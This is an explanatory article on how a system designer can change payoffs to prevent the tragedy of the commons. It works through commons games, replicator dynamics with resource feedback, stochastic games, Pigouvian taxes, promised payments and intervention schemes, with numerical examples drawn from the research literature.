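# How a system designer can change payoffs to prevent the tragedy of the commons

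## Why do selfish users deplete a shared resource?

The tragedy of the commons is the overuse or exhaustion of a shared resource by users who each act in their own interest. It can arise in any shared-resource system, meaning a set of agents who draw independently on one limited resource that heavy use degrades. Common examples are pastures, fisheries, groundwater and network bandwidth. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026), a review of the field, identifies two properties that such resources share: whatever one user takes is unavailable to the others, and keeping people out costs too much to be practical. One remedy is to let a designated agent, the system designer, change what users gain from their actions so that restraint is in their interest. The changes needed depend on why users take too much.

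### Hardin's herdsmen

The best-known answer comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) imagines a pasture open to all, where each herdsman decides whether to add one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds, so his gain is nearly +1. The extra grazing damages the pasture, but all the herdsmen share that damage, so his part of it is only a fraction of −1. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so do the others. Hardin credits the scenario to an 1833 pamphlet by the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd, who asked, "Why are the cattle on a common so puny and stunted?" (quoted in Econlib, an online economics library).

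A herdsman who wishes no harm and understands that overgrazing will ruin the pasture may still add another animal, because his restraint alone would save very little grass, and other people's cattle would eat most of it.

Pollution has the same structure in reverse, since users put something into the commons instead of taking something out. In an example from the lecture slides *A Whirlwind Tour of Game Theory*, each country can control its pollution at a cost of 3, and each country that pollutes imposes a cost of 1 on every other country. Polluting saves a country 3 and costs it nothing, so they all pollute. With 100 countries, each then bears a cost of 99 to avoid a cost of 3. Hardin thought that private property could protect a pasture, but nobody can fence the air, so for pollution he proposed coercive laws and taxes that make treating waste cheaper than dumping it.

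Hardin's arithmetic does not show how far overuse goes, because it values the next animal at nearly +1 however crowded the pasture is, which implies that herds grow without limit. On a real pasture, the next animal is worth less as the pasture gets more crowded. A model in which the payoff falls as total use rises gives a more exact answer.

### A worked example

Suppose that n users share a resource of size K. User i takes an amount xᵢ, the total taken is X, and each user earns xᵢ(K − X), the amount they take multiplied by the amount left. In *Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games*, Gilles, Mallozzi and Messalli (2021) use this game with K = 1 to model the commons, and they interpret K − X as the part of the resource that remains for the future. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) adds the condition that everyone earns zero once the total taken exceeds K.

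If the other users take a total of t, a user who takes x earns x(K − t − x). A selfish user chooses x to maximize these earnings. Setting the derivative K − t − 2x to zero gives the best reply, x = (K − t)/2, which is half of what the others leave. In a Nash equilibrium, no user can gain by changing only its own choice, so every user must be making its best reply at once. If all n users take the same amount, then t = (n − 1)x, which gives x = K/(n + 1).

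The social optimum is the set of choices that gives the highest total payoff to all users. The payoffs sum to X(K − X), which peaks at X = K/2. If the users split this total equally, each gets K/(2n). Other splits of the same total give the group the same payoff but change how much each member receives.

| | Each takes | Total taken | Each earns | All earn together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, general | K/(n + 1) | nK/(n + 1) | K²/(n + 1)² | nK²/(n + 1)² |
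| Social optimum, general | K/(2n) | K/2 | K²/(4n) | K²/4 |
| Nash equilibrium, K = 120, n = 5 | 20 | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Social optimum, K = 120, n = 5 | 12 | 60 | 720 | 3,600 |
| Nash equilibrium, K = 120, n = 99 | 1.2 | 118.8 | 1.44 | 143 |
| Social optimum, K = 120, n = 99 | 0.61 | 60 | 36.4 | 3,600 |

With K = 120 and five users, each user takes 20 and earns 400, although each would earn 720 if they all took 12. Hardin's reasoning applies again if they start at 12 each and one user takes 13 instead. That user earns 767, a gain of 47, while the other four each drop from 720 to 708, a combined loss of 48. The group as a whole loses only 1, and the other four have the same incentive to take more.

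Contrary to Hardin's account, the five users in the example stop short of ruining the resource. They take 100 of the 120 units, because taking another would reduce even the taker's own earnings. The game approaches ruin as the number of users grows. With 99 users, only 1.2 units remain, and the group earns about a twenty-fifth of what it could. Li and colleagues attribute this to each of the n users bearing only 1/n of the damage, a share that shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

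Whether the equilibrium is a tragedy depends on whose payoffs count. *Stochastic Dynamics in Game Theory* derives the same result from a model in which competing firms each choose how much to produce. The firms overproduce and reduce their own profits, but their customers presumably benefit from the low prices. The social optimum of a commons game is the best outcome for the users as a group, and it excludes the payoffs of anyone else they affect.

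### Reducing the choice to a Prisoner's Dilemma

Much of the theory of incentives reduces each user's choice to two options. A user cooperates by taking a sustainable amount and defects by taking more. In the five-user example, suppose each user can take either 12 or 20. If the other four take 12, a user earns 720 by taking 12 and 1,040 by taking 20. If the other four take 20, the user earns 336 by taking 12 and 400 by taking 20. Taking 20 earns a user more however many of the others do the same, but when all five take 20, each earns 400 instead of the 720 they would each earn if all took 12.

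Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. It has four payoffs: T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator; R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; and S, the "sucker's payoff" of a cooperator who meets a defector. The dilemma exists whenever T > R > P > S. *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation* (Han and Tran-Thanh, 2018) uses a two-player version in its calculations, with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. With these numbers, a player always earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, and defecting always lowers the other player's payoff by 2. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player 0, whereas mutual cooperation would give each of them 1.

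The simplified two-player game fixes the temptation at 1, whatever the other player does. But among the five users, the temptation falls from 320 when the others hold back to 64 when they do not, because an overused resource has less left to take.

### A one-period loss and a shrinking stock

The game so far lasts a single period, in which the five users together forgo 1,600. If the resource returns to 120 each day, as network bandwidth does, they forgo the same 1,600 every day. Fish and grass are different because what users take this year reduces what can grow next year.

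Economists usually describe such a stock with the Gordon–Schaefer model, developed for fisheries. A stock B grows each year by rB(1 − B/K), where r is its natural growth rate and K is here the largest stock the environment can support. Fishing removes qEB, where E is the amount of fishing effort and q measures how effective that effort is. Growth is fastest at K/2 and slow when the stock is very small or close to K. With K = 120 and r = 1, the stock can replace at most 30 units a year, when it stands at 60. A fleet can therefore land 25 units a year from a healthy stock indefinitely, but a fleet that keeps landing 40 will exhaust the stock, because the fish can't replace that many at any stock size.

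Li and colleagues describe a fishery that anyone may join. Boats keep arriving as long as fishing is profitable and stop only when revenue has fallen to cost. By then the stock has dropped to c/(pq), where c is the cost of a unit of effort, p is the price of fish, and q is the share of the stock caught per unit of effort. A lower cost of effort or a higher fish price therefore means a smaller stock and, at the extreme, a collapse. Li and colleagues also note that not every collapse is a tragedy of the commons, because a sole owner may find it profitable to sell off the entire stock if other investments grow faster than the fish do.

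Researchers differ on how bad an outcome must be to count as a tragedy. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) uses the word only when the resource level falls towards zero. By that standard, the five users with 20 units left have been wasteful but have not caused a tragedy. Preventing exhaustion is a more modest goal for a designer than reaching the social optimum, and claims of success in this literature depend a good deal on which goal the researchers had in mind.

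### Strategies that spread by imitation

A Nash equilibrium seems to presuppose users who can calculate one. Evolutionary game theory assumes much less: users look at how others are doing and tend to copy whoever does better. In a very large population the standard description is replicator dynamics, an equation in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. If x is the share of cooperators, then

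dx/dt = x(1 − x)(cooperators' payoff − defectors' payoff).

With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above and random encounters, a cooperator earns 2x − 1 on average and a defector earns 2x. Defectors earn 1 more at every value of x, so users switch to defecting, and cooperation declines in any population that starts with both types. A population that starts with 90% cooperators has about 6% after five units of time. The average payoff in this game equals x, so it falls from 0.9 to about 0.06, and every user ends up earning less than at the start.

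Small populations are noisier, and for them Han and Tran-Thanh use the Fermi rule. One user compares its payoff with that of another, and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the other's payoff minus the user's own. The number β is the selection intensity, which sets how strongly payoff differences, as opposed to chance, decide which strategies users copy. At β = 0 every comparison is a coin toss. At β = 0.1, a cooperator who meets a defector earning 1 more switches with a probability of 52.5%, and at β = 10 it switches almost without fail.

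Even a small bias of 52.5% compounds. Suppose that in a population of 100 a user very occasionally tries the other strategy at random, and that copying then either spreads that strategy to everyone or eliminates it. For cooperation to take over, it has to spread from one user to all 100 against the bias, and the odds multiply at each step. With β = 0.1 and no outside interference, Han and Tran-Thanh's formula gives a long-run share of cooperation of about 0.004%. The share is about 27% at β = 0.01 and 50% at β = 0. How much help cooperators need therefore depends heavily on β, which describes how people copy one another and can't be worked out from the payoffs.

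### The designer

Dinh, Bishop and Tran-Thanh (2020) motivate *Exploiting No-Regret Algorithms in System Design* with the example of selfish agents who deplete a common pool. They propose a designated agent, the system designer, who changes the others' payoffs by interfering whenever they act, until the users' self-interest leads them to maintain the resource. However, their theorems concern two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, whereas the users of a pasture can all gain together. They also assume that the designer fully controls the payoffs, which they acknowledge is a drawback because a real designer would have to modify existing payoffs at some cost.

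A designer is different from a user who punishes other users. The punisher bears the whole loss from punishing, but everyone shares the benefit, which is Hardin's problem again. If punishers earn less than their neighbours, they will become rarer as users imitate those who earn more. Many communities do police themselves successfully, though, as the political economist Elinor Ostrom pointed out in reply to Hardin. Han and Tran-Thanh place their decision-maker outside the population, where nobody copies it or competes with it. Their examples include the European Union, when it funds political parties that adopt a preferred policy, and a conservation body managing a region's wildlife. Such a decision-maker needs a budget and some way to see who cooperates.

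Not every change in payoffs makes the social optimum an equilibrium. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* proves that in the commons game, giving every user a bonus in proportion to the group's total earnings cannot do so, however large the bonus. The group's total peaks at the optimum, so a small extra take barely reduces it. In the five-user example, an extra take of 0.01 earns the user about 0.48 and lowers the group's total by 0.0001. A large bonus can bring users close to the optimum, but at the optimum itself each user still gains by taking slightly more. This is one reason economists favour a tax on the take itself.

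Dinh and colleagues cite three lines of work for the idea of a designer. Only cost-effective interference, the subject of Han and Tran-Thanh's paper, fits the idea closely. In it, an outside agent pays cooperators and tries to spend as little as possible. Dinh and colleagues also cite *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (2018), by Hilbe and colleagues. In a stochastic game, the players' actions help determine which game they play next. In one example from *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (2023), by Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, a cooperator gives up 1 and the other player gains 1.8, but a single defection moves both into a poorer game for the next round, where cooperation brings the other player only 1.3. The third citation, *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (2020), by Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, belongs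 to a literature in which payoffs shift gradually with the level of the resource. In the same literature, Vahmian and Paarporn couple the replicator equation to a second equation for the resource, which recovers when most users take little and declines when most take a lot. In both stochastic games and feedback games, the users' own actions change the resource, which changes the payoff from restraint, so nobody has to set the payoffs on purpose.

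## Can scarcity by itself restore restraint?

Lake Lanier is the main reservoir for the Atlanta area. When its level drops far enough, people use less water, and when the shortage ends they go back to using more. *Game theory shows how tragedies of the commons might be averted* (2016), a news release from the Georgia Institute of Technology, presents this cycle as the inspiration for a model in which no designer acts and users respond to how much of a resource is left because their payoffs depend on it. The lake is an imperfect example, since the model leaves out the water restrictions some counties imposed during shortages and the rain that helped end them.

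### The feedback equations

The model comes from *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016), which adds a second equation to replicator dynamics. As before, x is the share of cooperators. The letter n, which stood for the number of users in the previous section, now stands for the resource level, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (plentiful).

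dx/dt = x(1 − x)(cooperators' payoff − defectors' payoff)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)(θx − α(1 − x))

Cooperators restore the resource at rate θ and defectors deplete it at rate α. The factor n(1 − n) keeps n between 0 and 1. The four payoffs of the two-player game slide between their values in a depleted state, marked 0, and a plentiful state, marked 1:

A(n) = (1 − n) [R₀, S₀; T₀, P₀] + n [R₁, S₁; T₁, P₁]

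In each bracket, the first pair gives a cooperator's payoffs against a cooperator and a defector, and the second pair gives a defector's payoffs in the same order. Weitz and colleagues assume that defection gives a higher payoff in the plentiful state whatever others do, so T₁ > R₁ and P₁ > S₁. They let payoffs in the depleted state take any values.

A resource that is neither exhausted nor full holds steady only when restoration equals depletion, θx = α(1 − x), which gives x = α/(α + θ). If θ = 2 and α = 1, one cooperator makes up for two defectors, so the resource holds steady when a third of the users cooperate. It recovers when more cooperate and declines when fewer do. Payoffs don't affect this fraction, but they determine how much of the resource is left at the balance point and whether the population stays there.

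For users to stop switching as well, cooperators and defectors must earn the same. If, at x = α/(α + θ), cooperators have an advantage a in a fully depleted state and defectors have an advantage b in a fully plentiful one, then the cooperators' advantage at resource level n is (1 − n)a − nb, which is zero at n = a/(a + b). In the simplest example from Weitz and colleagues, the plentiful payoffs are R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, and the depleted state swaps the cooperator's payoffs with the defector's. With θ = 2 and α = 1, both a and b equal 4/3, so the system balances when a third of users cooperate and the resource is half full. A population that starts anywhere else circles this point forever without spiralling in or out.

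### Collapse, a steady resource or endless cycles

That perfect circling depends on the symmetry of the payoffs. In general the outcome depends on four differences between payoffs, for which Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, supply memorable names. A user can lead or follow a "gold rush" on a plentiful resource, and can lead or follow an "environmental movement" to save a depleted one. Two further examples from Weitz and colleagues, again with θ = 2 and α = 1, have these values:

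| | Formula | Cycling example | Steady example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from leading a movement | S₀ − P₀ | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Gain from following a movement | R₀ − T₀ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gain from leading a gold rush | T₁ − R₁ | 0.5 | 3 |
| Gain from following a gold rush | P₁ − S₁ | 0.25 | 1 |
| Resource level at the balance point | a/(a + b) | 0.67 | 0.40 |

In the cycling example, cooperation is the better choice whatever others do while the resource is below 0.5, and defection is the better choice whatever others do once it is above 0.75. Between those levels, a user does best by doing what the majority does. If most users are cooperating as the resource recovers, they keep cooperating past the balance point, and defectors start to spread only at about 0.75. Defection then takes over and persists until the resource has fallen below 0.5. Each swing goes further than the last because the losing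 type becomes rarer every time and needs longer to grow back. Weitz and colleagues call this an oscillating tragedy of the commons. They prove that the swings approach both extremes, with the population spending longer near each one every time.

In the steady example, the corresponding levels are 0.49 and 0.33, and between them a user does best by doing the opposite of what most others do. The share of cooperators falls when they become too common and rises when they become rare, so disturbances die out and the resource settles at 0.40.

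In general, the system cycles if the product of the two gains from following exceeds the product of the two gains from leading. These products are 0.375 and 0.125 in the cycling example, and 1.5 and 2.85 in the steady one. A larger reward for cooperating alongside other cooperators on a depleted resource can therefore do harm. In the steady example, the resource would start to cycle if R₀ − T₀ rose above 2.85.

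Vahmian and Paarporn restate the full set of conditions, which come to the following:

| Payoffs in the depleted state | Outcome |
|---|---|
| S₀ < P₀ | The resource collapses |
| S₀ > P₀, but T₀ − R₀ is at least (θ/α)(S₀ − P₀) | The resource collapses although some users still cooperate |
| S₀ > P₀, T₀ − R₀ is below that level, and the gains from leading have the larger product | The resource settles at a level above zero |
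| S₀ > P₀, and the gains from following have the larger product | The resource cycles between recovery and ruin |

A resource can collapse even when most users cooperate. Weitz and colleagues simulate a case in which cooperators restore the resource at a fifth of the rate at which defectors deplete it, so 83% of users must cooperate to sustain it. With S₀ = 4, the population settles at 75% cooperators and the resource disappears. With S₀ = 9 and everything else unchanged, 83% cooperate and the resource survives at about 21% of its maximum.

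When S₀ < P₀, the resource collapses even if cooperating would be the better choice among cooperators. A cooperative population restores the resource, but abundance makes defection attractive. Defectors then deplete the resource, and once it is depleted, nobody gains by being the first to hold back.

Whether scarcity can restore restraint therefore depends mostly on whether S₀ exceeds P₀, meaning that a user does better by holding back even when the neighbours do not. Vaccination plausibly meets this condition, because a vaccine protects the person who takes it, and the protection is worth more when disease is spreading. Weitz and colleagues give the example of bacteria that may gain an advantage by producing a nutrient while it is scarce. A bare pasture does not meet the condition, because other people's cattle will eat whatever grass a herdsman spares. For the five users in the previous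 section, heavy use by the others weakened the temptation to take more but never made restraint the better choice, and in these equations a weaker temptation is not enough to restore restraint.

In the news release, Joshua Weitz says that "idealism matters" because a small group of cooperators can eventually change conditions for everyone. This holds in his model only when S₀ > P₀. Otherwise, a small group of cooperators on a depleted resource earns less than its neighbours and shrinks.

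### Resources that recover on their own

In these equations the resource recovers only if cooperators restore it. But fish breed without help, and many pollutants break down by themselves. Tilman and colleagues extend the analysis to such resources. For a fishery, they use the Gordon–Schaefer growth equation with two levels of fishing effort, so the level at which the stock settles depends on the mix of users. Their n measures the stock on a scale from the level left when everyone fishes hard (n = 0) to the level left when everyone holds back. Some fish remain even at n = 0, because they assume that the high effort is low enough for the stock to survive.

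For a decaying pollutant the resource equation becomes very simple. If the decay rate is 1,

dn/dt = ε(x − n),

where n is the quality of the environment and ε is the speed at which it changes relative to users' behaviour. Quality drifts towards the share of cooperators. Where leading pays in both states, cycles still require the gains from following to have the larger product, but they also require ε to be below a critical value. In one example from Tilman and colleagues, the gains from following are 3 and 1 and the gains from leading are 2 and 1. Solving for the point at which the balance becomes unstable gives a critical ε of about 0.065. Above it the system settles down, and below it the system cycles, in swings that stop growing at a fixed size.

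Weitz and colleagues found that speed made no difference to whether their system cycled. Tilman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the fact that the resource in the original model cannot recover by itself. Only a change in behaviour can pull it back towards its balance point. A stock with its own growth and decay corrects itself, and a fast correction damps the swings before all users have switched. Their model reproduces the earlier result in the limit where this self-correction vanishes. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) reports a similar effect in a spatial model, where oscillation gives way to equilibrium once the resource updates fast enough.

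Delayed information about a resource does the same damage as a resource that is slow to change. In one part of *Optimal control policies for evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback* (2018), Paarporn, Eksin and colleagues model users who respond to public opinion about the resource, and this opinion lags behind the resource's true level. During a recovery, users still believe the resource is scarce and cooperate for too long, and during a decline they defect for too long. The delay enlarges the swings, and in one case it destabilises a resource that would be steady if users had accurate information.

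Tilman and colleagues find that the plain harvesting model of a fishery never produces cycles in which boats leave when the stock collapses and return when it recovers. In that model, a boat's profit depends on the stock and its own effort but not directly on what other boats do, so leading and following are equally profitable and the two products are equal. Cycles can appear if a way of fishing becomes more efficient as more people use it, because that adds to the gain from following.

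In the plain model, however, scarcity limits fishing only by eliminating the profit from it. High and low effort earn the same only when a unit of effort earns exactly what it costs, which is also the point at which boats stop entering an open fishery. Suppose that the stock from the previous section has K = 120 and r = 1, fish sell for 1, a unit of effort costs 0.3, and each unit catches 1% of the stock. The stock settles at 30, where the fleet spends 22.5 a year to land fish worth 22.5. With half the effort, the stock would settle at 75 and the fleet would earn a profit of about 16.9 a year.

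### Neighbours and local resources

All these equations assume that everyone meets everyone else and draws on one well-mixed resource. In *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons*, Lin and Weitz (2019) instead place 10,000 users on a square grid, where each interacts with its immediate neighbours and the resource spreads between sites at an adjustable rate.

Placing players on a grid can save a resource that the equations predict will collapse. This happens in part of the range where S₀ < P₀ but cooperation pays among cooperators, probably because clustered cooperators meet mostly one another. But when cooperation pays on a depleted resource only if others defect, the resource survives under fewer combinations of payoffs on the grid than in a mixed population.

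Lasting oscillation appeared on the grid only when the resource mixed instantly across it. In that case, a single large cluster of cooperators grew and shrank in widening swings until it died out. When the resource stayed in place, cooperation spread outwards in waves and left patches of restored resource for defectors to invade. Even without a grid, a finite population can't sustain the oscillating tragedy forever, because either cooperators or defectors eventually die out by chance during an extreme swing.

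### When defection leads to a poorer game

The users in these models copy whoever is currently earning more, without looking ahead or remembering what a particular neighbour did. If defection has the higher payoff at every resource level, they always end up defecting. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues, 2018) reports a different result for players who meet repeatedly and remember the last round.

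In the two-player example, a cooperator pays 1 to give the other player a benefit, which is 2 in a good game and 1.2 in a poorer one. The players play the good game after a round in which both cooperate, and the poorer one after any defection. Both games are Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which defecting always earns a player 1 more in the current round.

Cooperation still survives through a strategy called Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. A player using it cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. Suppose two such players are cooperating in the good game and one defects once. Both defect in the next round because their last choices differed, and both cooperate in the round after that because their last choices matched. The table below shows what the player who defected first earns in each round, and the two right-hand columns show the earnings from the same sequence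 of choices for players who never leave one game.

| | Defection leads to the poorer game | Good game only | Poorer game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player defects | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both cooperate | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total over three rounds | 2.2 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Total without the defection | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |

A player who defects once breaks even overall in the good game alone and gains 0.8 in the poorer game alone. If defection moves the players from the good game to the poorer one, the defector loses 0.8. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is then stable when 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c, where b₁ and b₂ are the benefits in the two games and c is the cost of cooperating. In a single unchanging game with benefit b, it is stable only when b ≥ 2c. Hilbe and colleagues confirmed the difference by simulating populations of 100 players who copied successful strategies. Cooperation became almost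 universal when defection led to the poorer game, but stayed low when either game was played alone.

Memory of one round is enough, but the players must also care about the future. Repeating the sum with later rounds discounted shows that a single defection still raises a player's total payoff if each round counts for less than 66% as much as the one before. A player who never forgives a defection ends cooperation for good after the first mistake, whereas Win-Stay, Lose-Shift returns to cooperation after one bad round. In the simulations, cooperation evolved only when players made the wrong move less than about 10% of the time.

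The transitions between the games must reward cooperation and penalise defection. Hilbe and colleagues tested all eight rules in which the number of cooperators alone decides the next game. Cooperation evolved under only two of them, and in both, mutual cooperation led to the good game and mutual defection to the poorer one. The game that followed a single defection did not affect stability, because both players defect in the next round and earn nothing in either game. If the resource recovers even after mutual defection, so that players return to the good game, the feedback no longer helps and the condition goes back to b₁ ≥ 2c.

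A test with four players shows how much the timing matters. The players could contribute to a common pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 after full cooperation and by 1 (no gain) after full defection. Depending on the version of the game, partial defection reduced the multiplier at once, gradually or only at the last step. In a comparison game, the multiplier stayed at 1.6.

| Effect of defection on the multiplier | Cooperation rate | Average payoff |
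|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.90 | 0.537 |
| Gradual | 0.77 | 0.459 |
| Delayed | 0.68 | 0.401 |
| None | 0.15 | 0.089 |

The players whose resource never deteriorated ended up the poorest, because they had so little reason to contribute.

Players may also need to know what state the resource is in. In the previous section's example from Kleshnina and colleagues, the good game returns after one round of the poorer one, whatever the players do. Players who could tell the games apart learned to cooperate, while those who could not mostly defected. But when the rule was changed so that the good game returned only if someone cooperated, both groups cooperated, and the uninformed players did so slightly more.

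These results concern small groups, and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift does not scale up easily. Its players defect for a round whenever the group's choices differ, so one person's mistake interrupts everyone's cooperation. If 100 users each made a mistake once in 100 rounds, about 63% of rounds would contain at least one mistake.

### What remains for a designer

A designer is most needed when S₀ < P₀, because then no user gains by being the first to spare a depleted resource. Weitz and colleagues conclude that averting the tragedy in their model requires users to do better by cooperating in a depleted state, even when others defect. Raising S₀ can also stop the cycles. In their cycling example, the resource would become steady if S₀ rose from 1 to anything above 1.5. A bonus for joint cooperation raises R₀ instead. When Paarporn and colleagues tried limited bonuses of this kind, the resource still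 ran out in every collapsing case they sampled.

A resource that survives without a designer may still need one to reach the social optimum. The fishery above keeps a quarter of its maximum stock indefinitely, but its users earn nothing from it.

Where users meet repeatedly, scarcity may fail to restore restraint because it arrives too slowly. A fish stock can take years to show the effects of overfishing, and by then the crews responsible have already made their profits. A designer could make the consequence come sooner, for example by cutting every boat's quota in the season after the total catch exceeds a limit. This would also penalise crews that had shown restraint, and it would work only if the designer could measure the catch promptly and the crews expected to be fishing there next season.

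## How large a change in payoffs makes restraint worthwhile?

When the five users each take 12 units, a user who takes 13 instead gains 47 and reduces the other four users' combined payoff by 48. If a designer charges 48 for each unit, the user loses 1 by taking the extra unit, and 12 becomes each user's best choice as long as the others also take 12. *Optimal policies for environmental assets under spatial heterogeneity and global awareness* (2025) traces this kind of tax to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed making private costs match the costs to society.

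### A tax on each unit taken

A user who takes x while the others take t, and who pays a tax of τ per unit, earns x(K − t − x) − τx. The best choice is where the derivative, K − t − 2x − τ, equals zero. At the social optimum with equal shares, x = K/(2n) and t = (n − 1)K/(2n), so the tax must be

τ = K(n − 1)/(2n).

The tax also equals the amount that the other users take at the optimum. Each extra unit a user takes lowers the payoff on every unit the others take by 1, so the tax equals the harm to them. It is 30 for two users, 48 for five and 59.4 for 99, and it never exceeds K/2, which is 60.

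The tax prevents overuse but can leave users worse off than overuse did. At 12 units each, a user earns 720, pays 576 in tax and keeps 144, compared with 400 in the tragedy. The tax leaves users worse off whenever there are two or more of them, because K²/(4n²) is then less than K²/(n + 1)². Users therefore have good reason to oppose the tax if the designer keeps the revenue. If the designer returns it in equal shares, each user ends up with 720.

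The refund must not depend on a user's own take. If the designer splits the revenue equally among the five users, each gets back a fifth of its own tax, the effective rate falls to 38.4, and everyone takes 13.6. The designer can avoid this by giving each user a quarter of what the other four paid. For an efficient outcome, *The w-value* (2025), a study of pollution control, requires that the fees for higher emissions go back to the polluters in full and that the polluters fund any subsidies for lower emissions.

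A uniform tax works only if users can reduce their total use. In *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation*, Kishor and Niyogi (2026) study users who must send a fixed number of computing jobs to servers of unequal speed. They prove that selfish users overload the fast servers and may leave idle some slow servers that an efficient allocation would use. Suppose many small users send a total of 5 jobs a second to two servers, one able to process 10 a second and the other 5. A server's average response time is 1 divided by its spare capacity. If every job goes to the fast server, each takes 0.2 seconds on average, and nobody gains by switching because the empty slow server takes just as long. Moving 0.86 jobs a second to the slow server would cut the overall average to 0.183 seconds. An equal charge on all jobs would not cause this shift, but an extra charge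 on the fast server, equivalent to about 0.07 seconds of waiting per job, would. Kishor and Niyogi propose such a penalty for using overloaded servers.

### A share in the group's earnings

A designer could give every user a stake in the group's success instead of charging for use. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* measures how large that stake must be. A game's selfishness level is the smallest number α such that, if every player receives α times the group's total payoff on top of its own, some social optimum becomes a Nash equilibrium. The level is 1 both in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here and in the four-player game from the previous section in which a common pot always grows by a factor of 1.6.

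In the commons game the level is infinite, meaning that no bonus of this kind is large enough, as shown earlier. If a user takes d more than its 12 units, it gains d(48 − d) and the group loses d². The gain exceeds α times the loss whenever d is less than 48/(1 + α), so for any α, a user still benefits from taking slightly more than 12 units.

The proof depends on users being able to take slightly more than the optimal amount. If they could take only whole units, a weight of 47 would be enough, and if they could take only 12 or 20, a weight of 5 would be. Even α = 1 closes 86% of the gap between the tragedy and the optimum, with each of the five users taking 15 and the group earning 3,375. The designer doesn't have to fund these incentives, because they are the same if each user keeps a sixth of its earnings and puts the rest into a pool that the group divides equally.

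Only complete pooling reaches the optimum, because with any finite α users still care more about their own earnings than about anyone else's. But if fishing takes effort, which the game leaves out, a crew that keeps only a fifth of its earnings under complete pooling will be tempted to stay in port.

The tax does not have to be exact, because the group's total earnings before tax barely change near their peak. If the designer charged 40 per unit instead of 48, each user would take 13.3 and earn 711 before tax, only 9 less than at the optimum.

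### Promised payments

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies a designer who cannot change the rules, forbid actions or collect fines. The designer can only promise payments that depend on what everyone does, and the players trust the designer to pay. The designer aims to make the desired action dominant, meaning at least as good as any alternative whatever the others do, and sometimes better. The amount the designer actually has to pay once the players respond is k.

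In one example, two agents each choose between a fast service and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast service earns 6, and an agent alone on the slow one earns 4. If both choose the same service, each earns half as much. An interested party wants them to choose different services, so it promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast service, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now does better on the fast service whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 does better on the slow one whatever agent 1 does. They therefore choose different services, and the interested party pays nothing because neither condition for payment is met.

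Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the least a designer must pay to bring about an outcome is the sum, over all players, of the most each could gain by deviating while the others comply. The designer can promise large payments to players who comply when others deviate, because those payments are never made if everyone complies. The designer pays nothing only if the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium.

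A guarantee can cost the designer nothing when users would all like to cooperate but none wants to go first. This can happen with a depleted resource, if users do better by cooperating when others cooperate but not when others defect. A designer could promise to compensate anyone who cooperates alone, and would owe nothing if everyone believed the promise and cooperated. But once the resource recovered and defection became the better choice, the designer would have to start paying.

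In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so the designer must pay each player 1 per round to offset that gain. This equals what each player gains from mutual cooperation. The designer must keep paying this amount unless the payments can shrink as the players learn.

The designer must pay much more in the commons game. If the other four users take 12 each, a user earns the most by taking 36, which brings in 1,296 instead of 720. The designer must therefore pay each user 576, or 2,880 in all, to raise the group's earnings from the resource by 1,600. A smaller subsidy fails even if it deters users from taking slightly more. Suppose the designer pays 48 for each unit below 20. A user who takes 12 collects a subsidy of 384, for a total of 1,104, but would earn 1,296 by giving up the subsidy and taking 36. For n users, the total payment needed is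 K²(n − 1)²/(16n). With six or more users, this exceeds the resource's maximum earnings of 3,600, and with 99 it is about 87,000.

Fines are cheaper than rewards because users who comply do not pay them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fine slightly above 1 for defecting makes cooperation dominant, so nobody pays it. Players can also create the penalty themselves by committing before the game to give up part of their payoff if they defect, as in *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026). These contracts are designed to produce a strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of players can gain by deviating together.

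Promised payments can encourage that kind of joint deviation. In the two-service example, the agents earn 10 between them by using different services. If both choose the fast service, they earn 6 between them, and agent 1 collects the promised 10, which it can share with agent 2. Monderer and Tennenholtz acknowledge that colluding players could exploit the offers and that a system failure could leave the interested party owing money it never expected to pay.

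### Threatening the resource itself

Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *The Theory of Intervention Games for Resource Sharing in Wireless Communications*, propose a scheme that uses no money. A manager installs a device that observes how heavily people use a network and responds by adding its own traffic or cutting off service. The manager announces the device's rule before users choose how much to use the network.

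One of their examples has the same payoffs as the commons game. For it, they derive an affine rule, meaning one in which the device's take rises in a straight line with overuse:

device's take = (n − 1)(X − K/2).

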